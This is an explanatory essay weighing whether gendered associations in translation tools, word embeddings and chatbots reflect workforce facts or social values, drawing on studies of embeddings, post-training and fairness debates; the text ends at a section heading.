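# Gender bias in machine learning outputs: do they reflect facts or social values?

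## How models pick up gendered patterns, and what "bias" means

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. When the examples are texts, pictures or decisions that people have made, the finished program, called a model, tends to reproduce the ways those people connected jobs, traits and roles with men or women. These learned links are called gender associations. Researchers have found them in translation software, image generators, chatbots and hiring tools (Amazon's recruiting program is a well-known case). Researchers disagree about whether these associations are information about the world or values that somebody put there, knowingly or not.

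Translation is the simplest case. Turkish has a single third-person pronoun, "o", which covers he, she and it. English speakers normally pick one of the three, so a program translating from Turkish usually adds a gender that the original lacks. In 2017 the news site Quartz published *Google Translate's gender bias pairs "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy"*, which included a "poem" of Turkish sentences and Google Translate's English versions. The Turkish didn't indicate anyone's gender, but Google Translate used "he" for the doctor, soldier and entrepreneur and "she" for the nurse, teacher and nanny.

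Google changed the product the following year. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced that "o bir doktor" would now return both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The first version of the feature produced the two translations separately. Because they often differed in more than gender, the program failed to show the pair for up to 40% of eligible queries. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, described a replacement that translates once, checks whether a neutral sentence has acquired a gender, rewrites it with the other gender, and confirms that nothing else has changed. Google extended this to Hungarian, Finnish and Persian.

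The repair worked only on single sentences, though there were plans to extend it to longer texts. In March 2021 Dora Vargha posted everyday Hungarian sentences, which Cybozu Labs reproduced, to show that Google Translate was still assigning "he" and "she" according to gender stereotypes. According to Google's help page in June 2026, Google Translate offered both masculine and feminine forms for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. General-purpose chatbots now translate too, and they have the same problem. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) used 3,950 test sentences in six languages without gendered pronouns. In contexts of leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate produced masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

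### From text to pattern

The association between doctors and men builds up in stages, though no one at Google wrote it as a rule. Each stage can strengthen, weaken or even reverse the pattern.

The raw material is co-occurrence, that is, which words turn up near which others. An older technique makes this easy to see. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. If every list has been scaled to unit length, the cosine is what results from multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up. Here is a toy embedding, invented for illustration, with only two numbers per word:

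- he = (0.6, 0.8)
- she = (−0.6, 0.8)
- nurse = (−0.28, 0.96)
- engineer = (0.28, 0.96)

The similarity of "nurse" and "she" is (−0.28 × −0.6) + (0.96 × 0.8) = 0.936, and the similarity of "nurse" and "he" is 0.600. For "engineer", the similarity is 0.936 with "he" and 0.600 with "she". Both jobs are fairly close to both pronouns, as expected, since all four words concern people. The gender association is the difference between the two similarities, 0.336.

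Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, measured such gaps in a real embedding, trained on Google News text, with 300 numbers per word. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The positions agreed moderately with American crowd workers' judgements of which jobs are stereotyped by gender (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more closely (0.81) with the positions in a second embedding, which a different algorithm had produced from web pages, so the pattern was not limited to one news corpus.

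The paper became famous for arithmetic on the lists of numbers that represent words. "Man" minus "woman" comes out close to "king" minus "queen", and also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". To find more such pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference between "she" and "he" and searched for two words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction, with a limit on how far apart the two could be. Ten crowd workers rated each of 150 resulting analogies. For 72 of them, such as queen and king, at least five workers judged the analogy appropriate, and for 29, such as sewing and carpentry, at least five judged it stereotyped.

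The analogies have held up less well than the rest of the paper. In *Fair is Better than Sensational: Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argued that the way researchers computed and used analogies had inflated some biases, a few of which may not have existed, and had perhaps hidden others. "Doctor" is the sensible way to complete the analogy in their title, but standard analogy programs exclude words that appear in the question. The pair search can't match "doctor" with itself either, because a word minus itself is zero, and zero has no direction to compare. Both methods therefore have to return a different word, which may look sexist for that reason alone. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they think analogies are a poor way to find them. Their objection doesn't apply to direct comparisons of similarity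 or to the later word-embedding association test, whose scores track labour statistics.

Co-occurrence is also imperfect evidence about the world because people write down what they find worth mentioning. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so counting word pairs alone would suggest that nursing is a male profession. Embeddings correctly placed "nurse" nearer to "she" because they draw on a wider range of surrounding words. Still, apart from any statistics quoted in its training text, a model has no data on base rates, meaning a group's share of a population, such as the share of engineers who are women. It has data only on how often, and in what connection, people write about that group.

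The way a program chooses its output can also increase gender skew. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a translation program commonly picks the most likely one. Suppose the probabilities for a sentence about a doctor are 60% for "he" and 40% for "she". A program that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time, turning a 60–40 split into 100–0. This is an example of amplification, which means that the output is more gender-skewed than the data or the real proportions it is compared with. A program that picks words at random according to their probabilities would keep the split at 60–40.

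Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, found both amplification and a partial match to reality. They had 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate sentences about occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, and compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country. GPT-5's Spanish translations matched the figures best, with a moderate correlation of 0.49, but every system produced too many masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers there, and the systems used the masculine for housekeepers more than twenty times as often as that share would predict. Spanish and French use the masculine as the default form for people in general, so it is more frequent in the training text whatever the job, and its overuse here should not be read as a belief that housekeepers are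 men.

### What post-training changes

Up to this point the model, called the base model, has only learned to predict text. In post-training, developers reward the behaviour they want, and this can change the gender pattern a good deal. The evidence is best for OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy of the model from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on about 2.1 million example requests with answers, a second stage uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, and a third rewards correct results on tasks that a program can check.

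Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked each of the four versions for short life stories about people in 15 occupations, leaving the gender open. A second program classified the main character as a man or a woman. On separate stories where the researchers had specified the gender, its classification was correct 90.5% of the time. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after the second stage and 3.14 times after the third. If 20% of the base model's characters in an occupation were women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share to about 44%. The margins of error of the three figures overlap widely, so the evidence for a rise over the base model is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the later stages.

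The stories preserved the ranking of jobs by gender. Carpenters and mechanics were still overwhelmingly male, secretaries and nurses overwhelmingly female, and the share of women among engineers was well below average. However, the stories had a larger share of women than the 2025 American workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the base model already showed this tendency. Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the fine-tuning examples but did not find it. Female words were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and most mentions of the occupations were male. Nobody has yet explained the shift, and the study covers one fairly small model, in English.

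According to The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI* (2024), GPT-2 mostly associated software engineers with men, while GPT-4 mostly associated them with women. GPT-2 dates from before developers routinely post-trained their models. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that every model associates engineers with men in every task.

Post-training has also shifted translation in this direction, though from a different starting point. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, had three related models translate English sentences whose only pronoun was "they" into Italian, where most job titles need a gender. The general model, Llama 2, chose the masculine in 85% of cases. Further training on multilingual text, including translations, made no difference, but instruction tuning, a form of post-training on worked examples of the task,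 lowered the share to 75%. It also improved the use of context. When a "she" in the English sentence settled the gender, Llama 2 produced the correct feminine form 23% of the time and the tuned model 52%. Accuracy for men dropped from 81% to 73%, so part of the gain came from shifting errors from women to men.

### The senses of "bias"

Researchers have called all of these results bias, but they have not always meant the same thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on algorithmic bias reports the criticism that language research defines the word vaguely and applies it inconsistently. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) clear up much of this confusion by defining bias neutrally as a systematic deviation from some norm or standard, so the word means little until someone specifies the standard.

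In statistics, bias is measured against a true quantity. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of a sample of people who average 210 cm in height, drawn from a population that averages 170 cm. The estimate is off by 40 cm, but no one has been wronged. Likewise, if women make up 40% of an occupation but are the main character in 60% of a model's stories about it, the model deviates from the real proportion by 20 percentage points.

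Engineers also speak of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a learning method needs to get from past examples to new cases. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, so every method has to favour some over others. These assumptions can affect people even when the data contain no errors. Stinson describes a standard method for sorting data into clusters, which places the centre of each cluster so as to keep the total distance to the data points small. If it is set to find two clusters in data with one large, spread-out group and one small group far away, it may put both centres inside the large group and treat the small one as stray points, because that keeps the total distance smaller.

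In ethics and law, the standard concerns how people ought to be treated. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. Predictions that match past records are statistically unbiased, but they may still be morally biased, for instance if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender. It also matters how a rule is used. Alphabetical order is harmless for queues at a conference desk, but Stinson reports that school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start.

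Gender bias in translation can be measured by two reasonable but very different standards. According to Johnson, Google counts a translation as biased if it specifies a gender that the source left unspecified. The rewriting method removed at least 90% of this bias for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. Farkas and Németh (2022), in *How to measure gender bias in machine translation*, also studied Hungarian, but one of their reference points was the actual distribution of men and women across occupations.

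Suppose that 90% of nurses are women. A program that always writes "she is a nurse" fails both tests, because it adds a gender and presents all nurses as women. If it writes "she" nine times out of ten, it matches the real proportions but is still biased every time by Google's measure. Showing both forms passes Google's test, but makes half of the nurses men, which is five times their real share. Readers who want to know who works in hospitals have good reason to judge these programs differently from readers who want a faithful translation.

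A stereotype is a belief or association that ascribes a trait or role to people because of their group, even if the statistic behind it is true. Most nurses may well be women, but writing "she" for an unknown nurse for that reason still applies a stereotype. A stereotyped output may therefore be accurate or inaccurate, and whether anyone should act on an accurate one is a separate question.

People draw three different conclusions from the same outputs. Some hold that gendered outputs mainly reflect facts, because men and women are unevenly distributed across jobs and roles, and the data reflect this. Others hold that value choices shape the outputs throughout, from what writers thought worth mentioning to what developers decided to reward. Still others hold that it depends on the question, since "what share of engineers are women?" has a factual answer, while "who is the best engineer?"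 has no answer until someone decides what makes an engineer good.

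## The view that gendered outputs report facts

People who hold this view think that a model trained on human writing gives information about the world the writers describe. In Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan said that an AI trained on human language "represents cultural facts and statistics about the world". On this view, if a chatbot asked to describe the best engineer describes a man, its answer reflects the fact that most engineers are men, and people who dislike the answer are objecting to the makeup of the profession rather than to the software.

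Caliskan and her co-authors supplied the best evidence for the view, but they did not go nearly as far as others, who have argued that algorithms cannot be biased at all, or that a good algorithm will correct the bias in its inputs.

### The association test

The evidence dates from 2017, when Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In the original test, people pair words with categories as fast as they can. They are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. An embedding has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used the cosine similarity between words instead.

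The test needs two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each word w that is being tested gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine between w and the words in A − average cosine between w and the words in B

A positive score means that w is closer to the career words. The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names:

effect size = (average score in X − average score in Y) ÷ standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together

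Suppose that John scores 0.3, Paul 0.1, Amy −0.1 and Joan −0.3. The men's names average 0.2 and the women's −0.2, so the gap is 0.4. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.224, gives an effect size of 1.79. The highest possible value is 2, which occurs when the men's names all have the same score and the women's names all have the same lower score.

The real test used eight male names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill) and eight female ones (Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna). Career words included "executive", "salary" and "office", and family words included "home", "parents" and "wedding". To check whether the gap was due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues compared it with the gaps from other ways of dividing the same sixteen names into two groups of eight. At most about one division in a thousand gave a larger gap.

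They ran two more gender tests, which compared school subjects with words such as "he", "son", "she" and "daughter". The main embedding came from 840 billion words of web text, and they repeated all the tests with a second embedding built from Google News.

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size, web text | Effect size, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
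| Maths and arts | Male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.24 | 1.24 |

By the usual convention, an effect size of 0.8 already counts as large. However, these effect sizes are not comparable with those from studies of people, because the "subjects" here are words. The size of the first effect also depends on which names are used. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, found the same pattern with the original sixteen names in an embedding of Wikipedia and newswire text, but found only minor differences between male and female names when they used a much longer list of baby names.

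### From words to jobs

A link between women and family words could be pure prejudice, so it does not show that the outputs report facts. Caliskan and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 50 occupation words, such as "engineer". For each occupation, they took the average similarity to eight female words, subtracted the average similarity to eight male words, and divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen similarities. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

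This is an impressive result for a program whose only input was text. It also connects to the translations of "o bir doktor". Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) put the same 50 occupations through Google Translate from a language without gendered pronouns in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. Google Translate produced "she" for about a quarter of them, and the embedding scores predicted almost perfectly which ones.

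The associations also change as the workforce changes. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, examined a separate embedding for each decade of American text from 1910 to 1990. In every decade, the gender associations of occupations correlated with census figures. On average, the embeddings associated occupations more with men than with women, but this association weakened steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those jobs grew. This is hard to explain if the associations are only an old prejudice that writers hand down.

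The match is weaker elsewhere. Sutton and colleagues compared the gender associations of 62 occupations with British employment statistics and found a correlation of 0.57. Their list of the most male occupations included "secretary", probably because newspapers often write about secretaries of state. An embedding represents all of a word's meanings with one list of numbers, so the politician and the office worker share a gender association.

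Even a very high correlation does not show that a model gets the shares right. If a model halved the share of women in every occupation, real shares of 10%, 40% and 90% would become 5%, 20% and 45%. The correlation would be a perfect 1, but the model would be wrong about every job. The scores in the 2017 test were not percentages, so they could rank occupations but could not, by themselves, give the share of women in any of them. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the share of men in pictures generated by newer systems correlated at 0.87 with US job data, but the pictures exaggerated existing imbalances. The language models in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) exaggerated them too.

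Garg and colleagues found evidence that the associations can contain information about levels, at least on average. In the Google News embedding, occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women had no measurable gender association, as one would expect if the zero point were right. A given score also meant much the same thing in different periods, with a lean towards men of 0.05 on their scale corresponding to a workforce about 12% female whichever decade the text came from. A program that turns the associations into pronouns or pictures may still discard this information.

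But another result from the same study is harder to explain on this view. Garg and colleagues predicted the embedding's associations from the real shares of men and women in each occupation and from crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. The ratings remained a strong predictor, but the job shares no longer added anything statistically detectable. Because stereotypes and job shares overlap a good deal, this doesn't prove that the shares are irrelevant, but it suggests that the embedding reflects what people think about jobs more than who does them.

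### Facts about text and facts about the world

In Language Log's *The new AI is so lifelike it's prejudiced!*, a reader asked whether the program was prejudiced or knew the facts about occupations and gender, and the linguist Mark Liberman replied, "Neither one." He said it contained only facts about which words occur together in a large sample of web text, and that these happen to mirror facts about the world, "or at least the facts of text on the web". In a critique of the 2016 draft, Schmidt similarly objected to its inferring meaning too easily from similarity between lists of numbers.

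A defender can reply that people also learn most of what they know about distant places and times from text. A historian who reads about Roman trades in Latin learns about the trades, not only about Latin. Whether a model's outputs report facts depends on how reliable the text is on the point in question, and text has turned out to be fairly reliable on the shares of men and women in different jobs.

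I think that reply works for occupations, because official statistics exist to check them against. It doesn't carry over to associations in general.

No official statistic measures how much women belong with the arts or with family life. In a passage that Language Log reproduced, Narayanan distinguished biases in text that are prejudices from those that are facts about the world, and said that algorithms "don't have a good way of telling these apart".

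Comparing text across languages does not settle the matter either. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the association test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. The pattern in its title could mean that writers in richer countries exaggerate the differences between men and women, or that men and women there differ more in the subjects and careers they choose.

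### Bias as information

Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, gives the view its philosophical basis. In a Q&A about the paper, Bryson considered whether engineers could simply fix the bias, since it was in a machine, and answered in part that "Bias is how we know anything at all." Bryson means bias in the neutral sense of prior information, much like the inductive bias that every learning method needs. In this sense, expecting nurses to be women is the same sort of bias as expecting flowers to be pleasant.

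In the 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that "bias is meaning" and that removing bias removes information. They reserved the word "prejudice" for biases with harmful consequences, and held that nothing in the data distinguishes these from other biases. Their example was a program that has learned which occupations are stereotypically male. The association is harmful when the program is used to judge job applicants, but it is the information required to work out from historical job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

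Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True*, argued that the study showed only that "some biases reflect some aspects of historic reality". Bryson was answering someone who had suggested that the study proved prejudices true, and called this the most terrible thing anyone had said about the work. People tested for implicit associations link good with the right hand and bad with the left much more readily than the reverse. This association survives in the culture even though hardly anyone in Europe has believed for centuries that the left side of the body is bad. The embeddings also placed African American names further from pleasant words than European American names. Bryson guesses that names from a culture's dominant group acquire pleasant associations, in which case the difference is not evidence about the people who have the other names.

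Bryson offered a hypothesis that supports much of the factual view. She hypothesized that stereotypes may just be real regularities that society has decided to change. For example, society decided that women should have careers. People reached that decision through explicit negotiation, since the historical record alone would have supported the opposite conclusion. A machine might likewise need both learned regularities and a separate set of explicit rules about how to act on them.

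*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the general argument that learning requires bias to a 1980 paper by Mitchell. Every learner must favour some generalisations over others, so some biased learners are more accurate than a completely unbiased one. It doesn't follow that more bias generally means more accuracy, or that every bias is an improvement. A translation program needs assumptions about grammar and context to work at all, but that doesn't mean it needs to assume doctors are men.

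Bryson could accept this, because the claim was only that nobody can identify the bad associations by looking at the mathematics, and that deleting associations wholesale would also delete things people need to know. These are reasons to be careful about which associations to remove, but they leave open whether any particular one is true.

### Can a formula be biased?

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, made the much bolder claim that algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias" in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020). Domingos concedes that data and data scientists can be biased, but argues that a machine-learning algorithm is a complex formula with no knowledge of race or gender, and can no more be sexist than y = ax + b can. On this view, "debiasing" an algorithm means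 adding bias. For instance, a credit-scoring program that must accept equal numbers of men and women may have to reject better-qualified applicants.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. One could in principle subtract the bias from x first, but people seldom know how large it is. Gelman agreed with Domingos that bias is relative to a model and a situation, and that trying to remove it can make things worse. But he thought Domingos was wrong to assume that existing systems for credit or parole were unbiased to start with, since people had chosen their structure and inputs.

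Part of the dispute is about the word "algorithm". One commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that it can mean either the general procedure for learning from data or the trained model that the procedure produces. Domingos's argument is plausible for the procedure but fails for the model, which scores the CV or draws the engineer. Stinson's clustering example showed that even the procedure can be biased. Stinson prefers a meaning between these two, a set of rules for a particular task.

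After the concession about data, Domingos is left with a narrower position that is easier to defend, which is that if the data are the problem, people should correct the data and not the predictions. Whether this works depends on what a model does with bad data.

### The regression argument

Stucchio (2016) argued in a blog post that a model with sufficiently informative inputs will correct the bias in them. The argument uses linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a number, called its coefficient, and adding up the results. The program chooses the coefficients only to minimize the squared errors, so if gender doesn't help to predict the outcome, its coefficient will be close to zero.

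In an invented example, four people apply for engineering jobs. The entrance test unfairly takes 10 points off every woman's score, but the applicants' later performance on the job is measured fairly.

| Applicant | Test score | Later performance | Prediction without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Second man | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| First woman | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| Second woman | 70 | 80 | 74 |

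If the program has only the test scores, the best-fitting formula is performance = 18 + 0.8 × score. It overrates the men by 4 points on average and underrates the women by 4. The second man and the second woman are equally good engineers, but the formula predicts 8 points less for her than for him. The formula has the form y = ax + b and does not include gender, but it still passes on the unfairness of the test.

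When the program is also given each applicant's gender, the best-fitting formula becomes performance = score + 10 for women, and all four predictions are exactly right. The program calculates the missing 10 points from the women's job performance, which was better than their scores predicted, so nobody has to tell it that the test was unfair. Hiding gender from the program, which many people would regard as fair, prevents this correction.

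Stucchio got the same result in a simulation of 1,000 people. Two test scores each understated one group's ability by half a unit, and the regression offset the penalty by giving membership of that group a positive coefficient of about 0.32. The correction disappeared when Stucchio removed the group label, but partly returned when the data included other features more common in the group. The simulated groups were racial, but the arithmetic is the same for gender. Stucchio also cites research on college admissions in which tests and school exams were mildly biased against women, so an accurate model would raise women's predicted grades slightly.

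The statistics are sound, within limits. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) likewise concludes that including group membership is a straightforward way to deal with errors in the inputs, provided that the outcome is measured correctly. Stucchio also admits that the extra 10 points could mean either that the test is unfair to women or that women outperform equally able men for some other reason. Regression cannot distinguish between these explanations. This may not matter for prediction, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the output reflects a fact about women or a fault in the test.

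The argument fails when the outcome is a biased judgement. Suppose measured performance is replaced with ratings from a manager who also takes 10 points off every woman. The two women then have ratings of 50 and 70, identical to their test scores, and the best-fitting formula is rating = score, with a coefficient of zero for gender. The formula predicts the ratings perfectly and appears unbiased, but both women are still rated 10 points lower than they should be. If the test had been fair and only the manager biased, the program would have learned to subtract 10 points from women, which could be mistaken for a finding that they were worse engineers.

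*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this problem label bias and describes it as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed that when a program is trained on a stand-in for the true outcome, adding an input can make its predictions of that outcome worse. Their example is a program that uses arrests to predict crime. Of two people with the same criminal record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the person's address therefore improves the prediction of arrests but shifts the estimate of criminal behaviour in the wrong direction.

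Stucchio could naturally reply that the model should predict a better outcome. Whether a borrower repays a loan or a student finishes a degree doesn't depend on what anybody thinks of them. Where such records exist, the regression argument is strong, and it counts against the common assumption that any model with access to gender must be discriminating unfairly. The argument is weaker for promotions, performance reviews and past hiring decisions, because each of them is somebody's opinion.

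The difficulty is more basic for a chatbot, because its base model learns to predict human writing. Better training makes it match that writing more closely, including any mistaken beliefs in it, and training includes no separate set of facts about engineers to correct those beliefs.

This also weakens another of Stucchio's arguments, that a conclusion about people is more likely to be true when many different algorithms reach it. Agreement does rule out some technical errors, such as a quirk of one embedding method. But ten programs that learn from the same manager's ratings will all reach the same wrong conclusion about the women.

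### Accurate figures in the wrong place

A model's figure for engineers can mislead even if it is exactly right. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning how far people can properly extend it to cases they have not observed. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unstated, of the circumstances in which it holds. If that idea is wrong, it leads to bad conclusions about new cases, however accurate the statistic is.

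If 15% of the engineers working in a country are women, that figure may be badly wrong for this year's engineering graduates, because the workforce includes people who trained forty years ago. It may also be badly wrong for a neighboring country. Word embeddings are especially prone to being misapplied in this way because each has a single association for "engineer", drawn from all the years and places its text covered, with no label to show where it applies. Bryson's phrase "historic reality" is apt because an association may have been accurate when people wrote the text but be out of date when someone uses it.

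A defender of the factual view can argue that Munton thinks the flaw affects harmless statistics as well as sensitive ones, so it is not a special objection to reporting facts about gender. The remedy is to attach a date and a place to the statistic. This is a fair answer for a chatbot that replies in sentences, because it can state which country and year a figure comes from, but a picture of a man in a hard hat can't convey that qualification.

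Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, adds that knowing how things are can conflict with learning how they could be. Where most engineers are men, a person who expects the next one to be a man will usually be correct, but always expecting this may make it harder to learn how many women would do the job if circumstances were different. Munton argues that this can justify some forms of ignoring base rates. But it would be a poor reason to give the wrong number to someone who asks what share of engineers are women now.

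## The view that gendered outputs carry value choices

People who hold this view think that when a chatbot describes the best engineer as a man, we learn about the people who wrote its training text and those who trained it, and very little about engineers. Catalyst, an organisation concerned with women at work, argues in *AI is What We Design It to Be* that AI "by definition, is not neutral" and reflects the biases of those who build it. Some philosophers go further and argue that no program that learns from data and affects people's lives could be free of values, however carefully it was built.

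### "Values, not intelligence"

The everyday version of the argument starts from how developers make chatbots. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A base model learns by predicting text that people wrote. It earns the same credit for predicting a false sentence as for predicting a true one.
2. Post-training then rewards the answers that trainers prefer.
3. Neither kind of training checks an answer about the best engineer against evidence about engineers.
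4. What people write about engineers, and which answers trainers prefer, depend partly on their values.
5. So "the best engineer is a man" shows the values of writers and trainers. It is no finding about engineers, and the model did not reach it by intelligence.

Engineering illustrates the claim about writers' values. According to a London School of Economics blog post, engineers learn in their informal training that their profession is a meritocracy. Anyone who accepts this has to conclude that women are scarce in engineering for fair reasons, and so uses the current state of the profession as the standard for judging it. A model trained on text by such people will learn that standard along with facts about engineering.

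*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that trainers pass on a preference for "fluency over truth, confidence over caution" through post-training. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes furthest, describing chatbots' underlying programs as "formal language models, not knowledge models", for which accuracy is not a relevant criterion and cannot easily become one.

That last claim is much too strong, because predicting text well can require accurate knowledge of the world. Much of what people write is true, so a model will make fewer mistakes continuing a chemistry textbook or an employment report if it has somehow stored the chemistry or the employment figures. Similarly, students earn exam marks by matching an answer key, and the most practical way to match a long one is usually to learn the subject.

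There is direct evidence that models do this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) summarises a series of studies in which researchers found a simple notion of truth in models' internal numbers. It is fairly robust for common, simple facts, and adjusting these numbers makes the models' answers more truthful. Post-training can also reward accuracy, as the last stage of OLMo 3's training does on tasks that a program can check. Even the remedy in *The Polite Liar*, rewarding models for admitting that they don't know, assumes that trainers could reward honesty about evidence if they chose to.

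However, the "truth" in these studies means consistency with the majority of the training examples. That works well for facts such as the capital of Hungary, but less well where most writers share a mistake. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The models did not improve steadily during training. They switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, which would include a popular stereotype about engineers.

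The argument should therefore drop its contrast between values and intelligence. A model can contain a great deal of information about engineers and still repeat somebody's values about them, as people do. The argument also fails for questions such as what share of engineers are women, where the text is good evidence and official statistics can confirm the answer. It still holds for "who is the best engineer?", because no amount of accurate text settles what should count as best, and the model's answer has to rely on some standard.

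An output that isn't evidence about engineers doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's values either. Grammar probably explains much of the excess of masculine housekeepers in Spanish translations, and a program that always picks the most likely word can exaggerate a gender gap without anyone intending it. No one has identified the choice that put more women into OLMo 3's stories. Anyone who says that an output carries values should be able to identify the decision responsible.

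### Johnson's case against value-free algorithms

Better training could in principle resolve a complaint about how companies train chatbots today, but not the objection that the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (not the Johnson who wrote about Google Translate) raises in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024). In a 2018 survey that Johnson cites, 40% of people thought that computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, and 58% thought that programs would always reflect it. Johnson argues, for three reasons, that even a superhuman engineer with no boss to please and no profit to make could not build a value-free program for making decisions about real people.

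Data alone never determine a single conclusion, so every learning method needs some inductive bias. Suppose a company's records cover twenty engineers. The ten who did well were all men with degrees from the local university, and the ten who did badly were all women with degrees from elsewhere. Now a woman with a local degree applies. "Men do well" and "local graduates do well" fit the records equally, but they make opposite predictions about her. Further records might rule out one of these rules, but others would always remain. Johnson calls the hope of reasoning from facts alone "Dragnet objectivity", a term borrowed from the philosopher Louise Antony that refers to the television detective who wanted just the facts.

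Most defenders of value-free science accept this much, but they would limit the extra assumptions to "epistemic" values, meaning ones that help people reach the truth. The usual list, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. On this view, a programmer who prefers a simple formula to a complicated one is making a technical choice, not a political one.

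Johnson, adapting an argument from the philosopher Helen Longino, next denies that anyone can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones. Part of the argument is about how to justify the list of epistemic values. Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones. Longino pointed out that where accepted theories have left out women, this requirement favours new theories that also leave them out, and she proposed novelty as a rival virtue. The choice between consistency and novelty is therefore partly political. Anyone who appeals to consistency or simplicity to settle it is assuming the disputed list.

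Johnson also argues that what a virtue such as simplicity amounts to depends on the society. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. The trials had not taken into account that women on average metabolise the drug differently. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. One dose for everybody was the simple option, but Johnson argues that in a society that treated the male body as the normal one, this meant a dose that suited men.

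This is a good example of harm, but it's less clear that it proves the philosophical point. A critic can say that the researchers simply made a factual mistake. Separate doses would have been more accurate, and accuracy is on Kuhn's list, so science that was better by purely epistemic standards would have protected the women. Johnson's best answer is that Kuhn's list doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, or which differences between people are worth checking. Those decisions depend on whose problems the researchers have in mind.

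### Which mistakes are worse?

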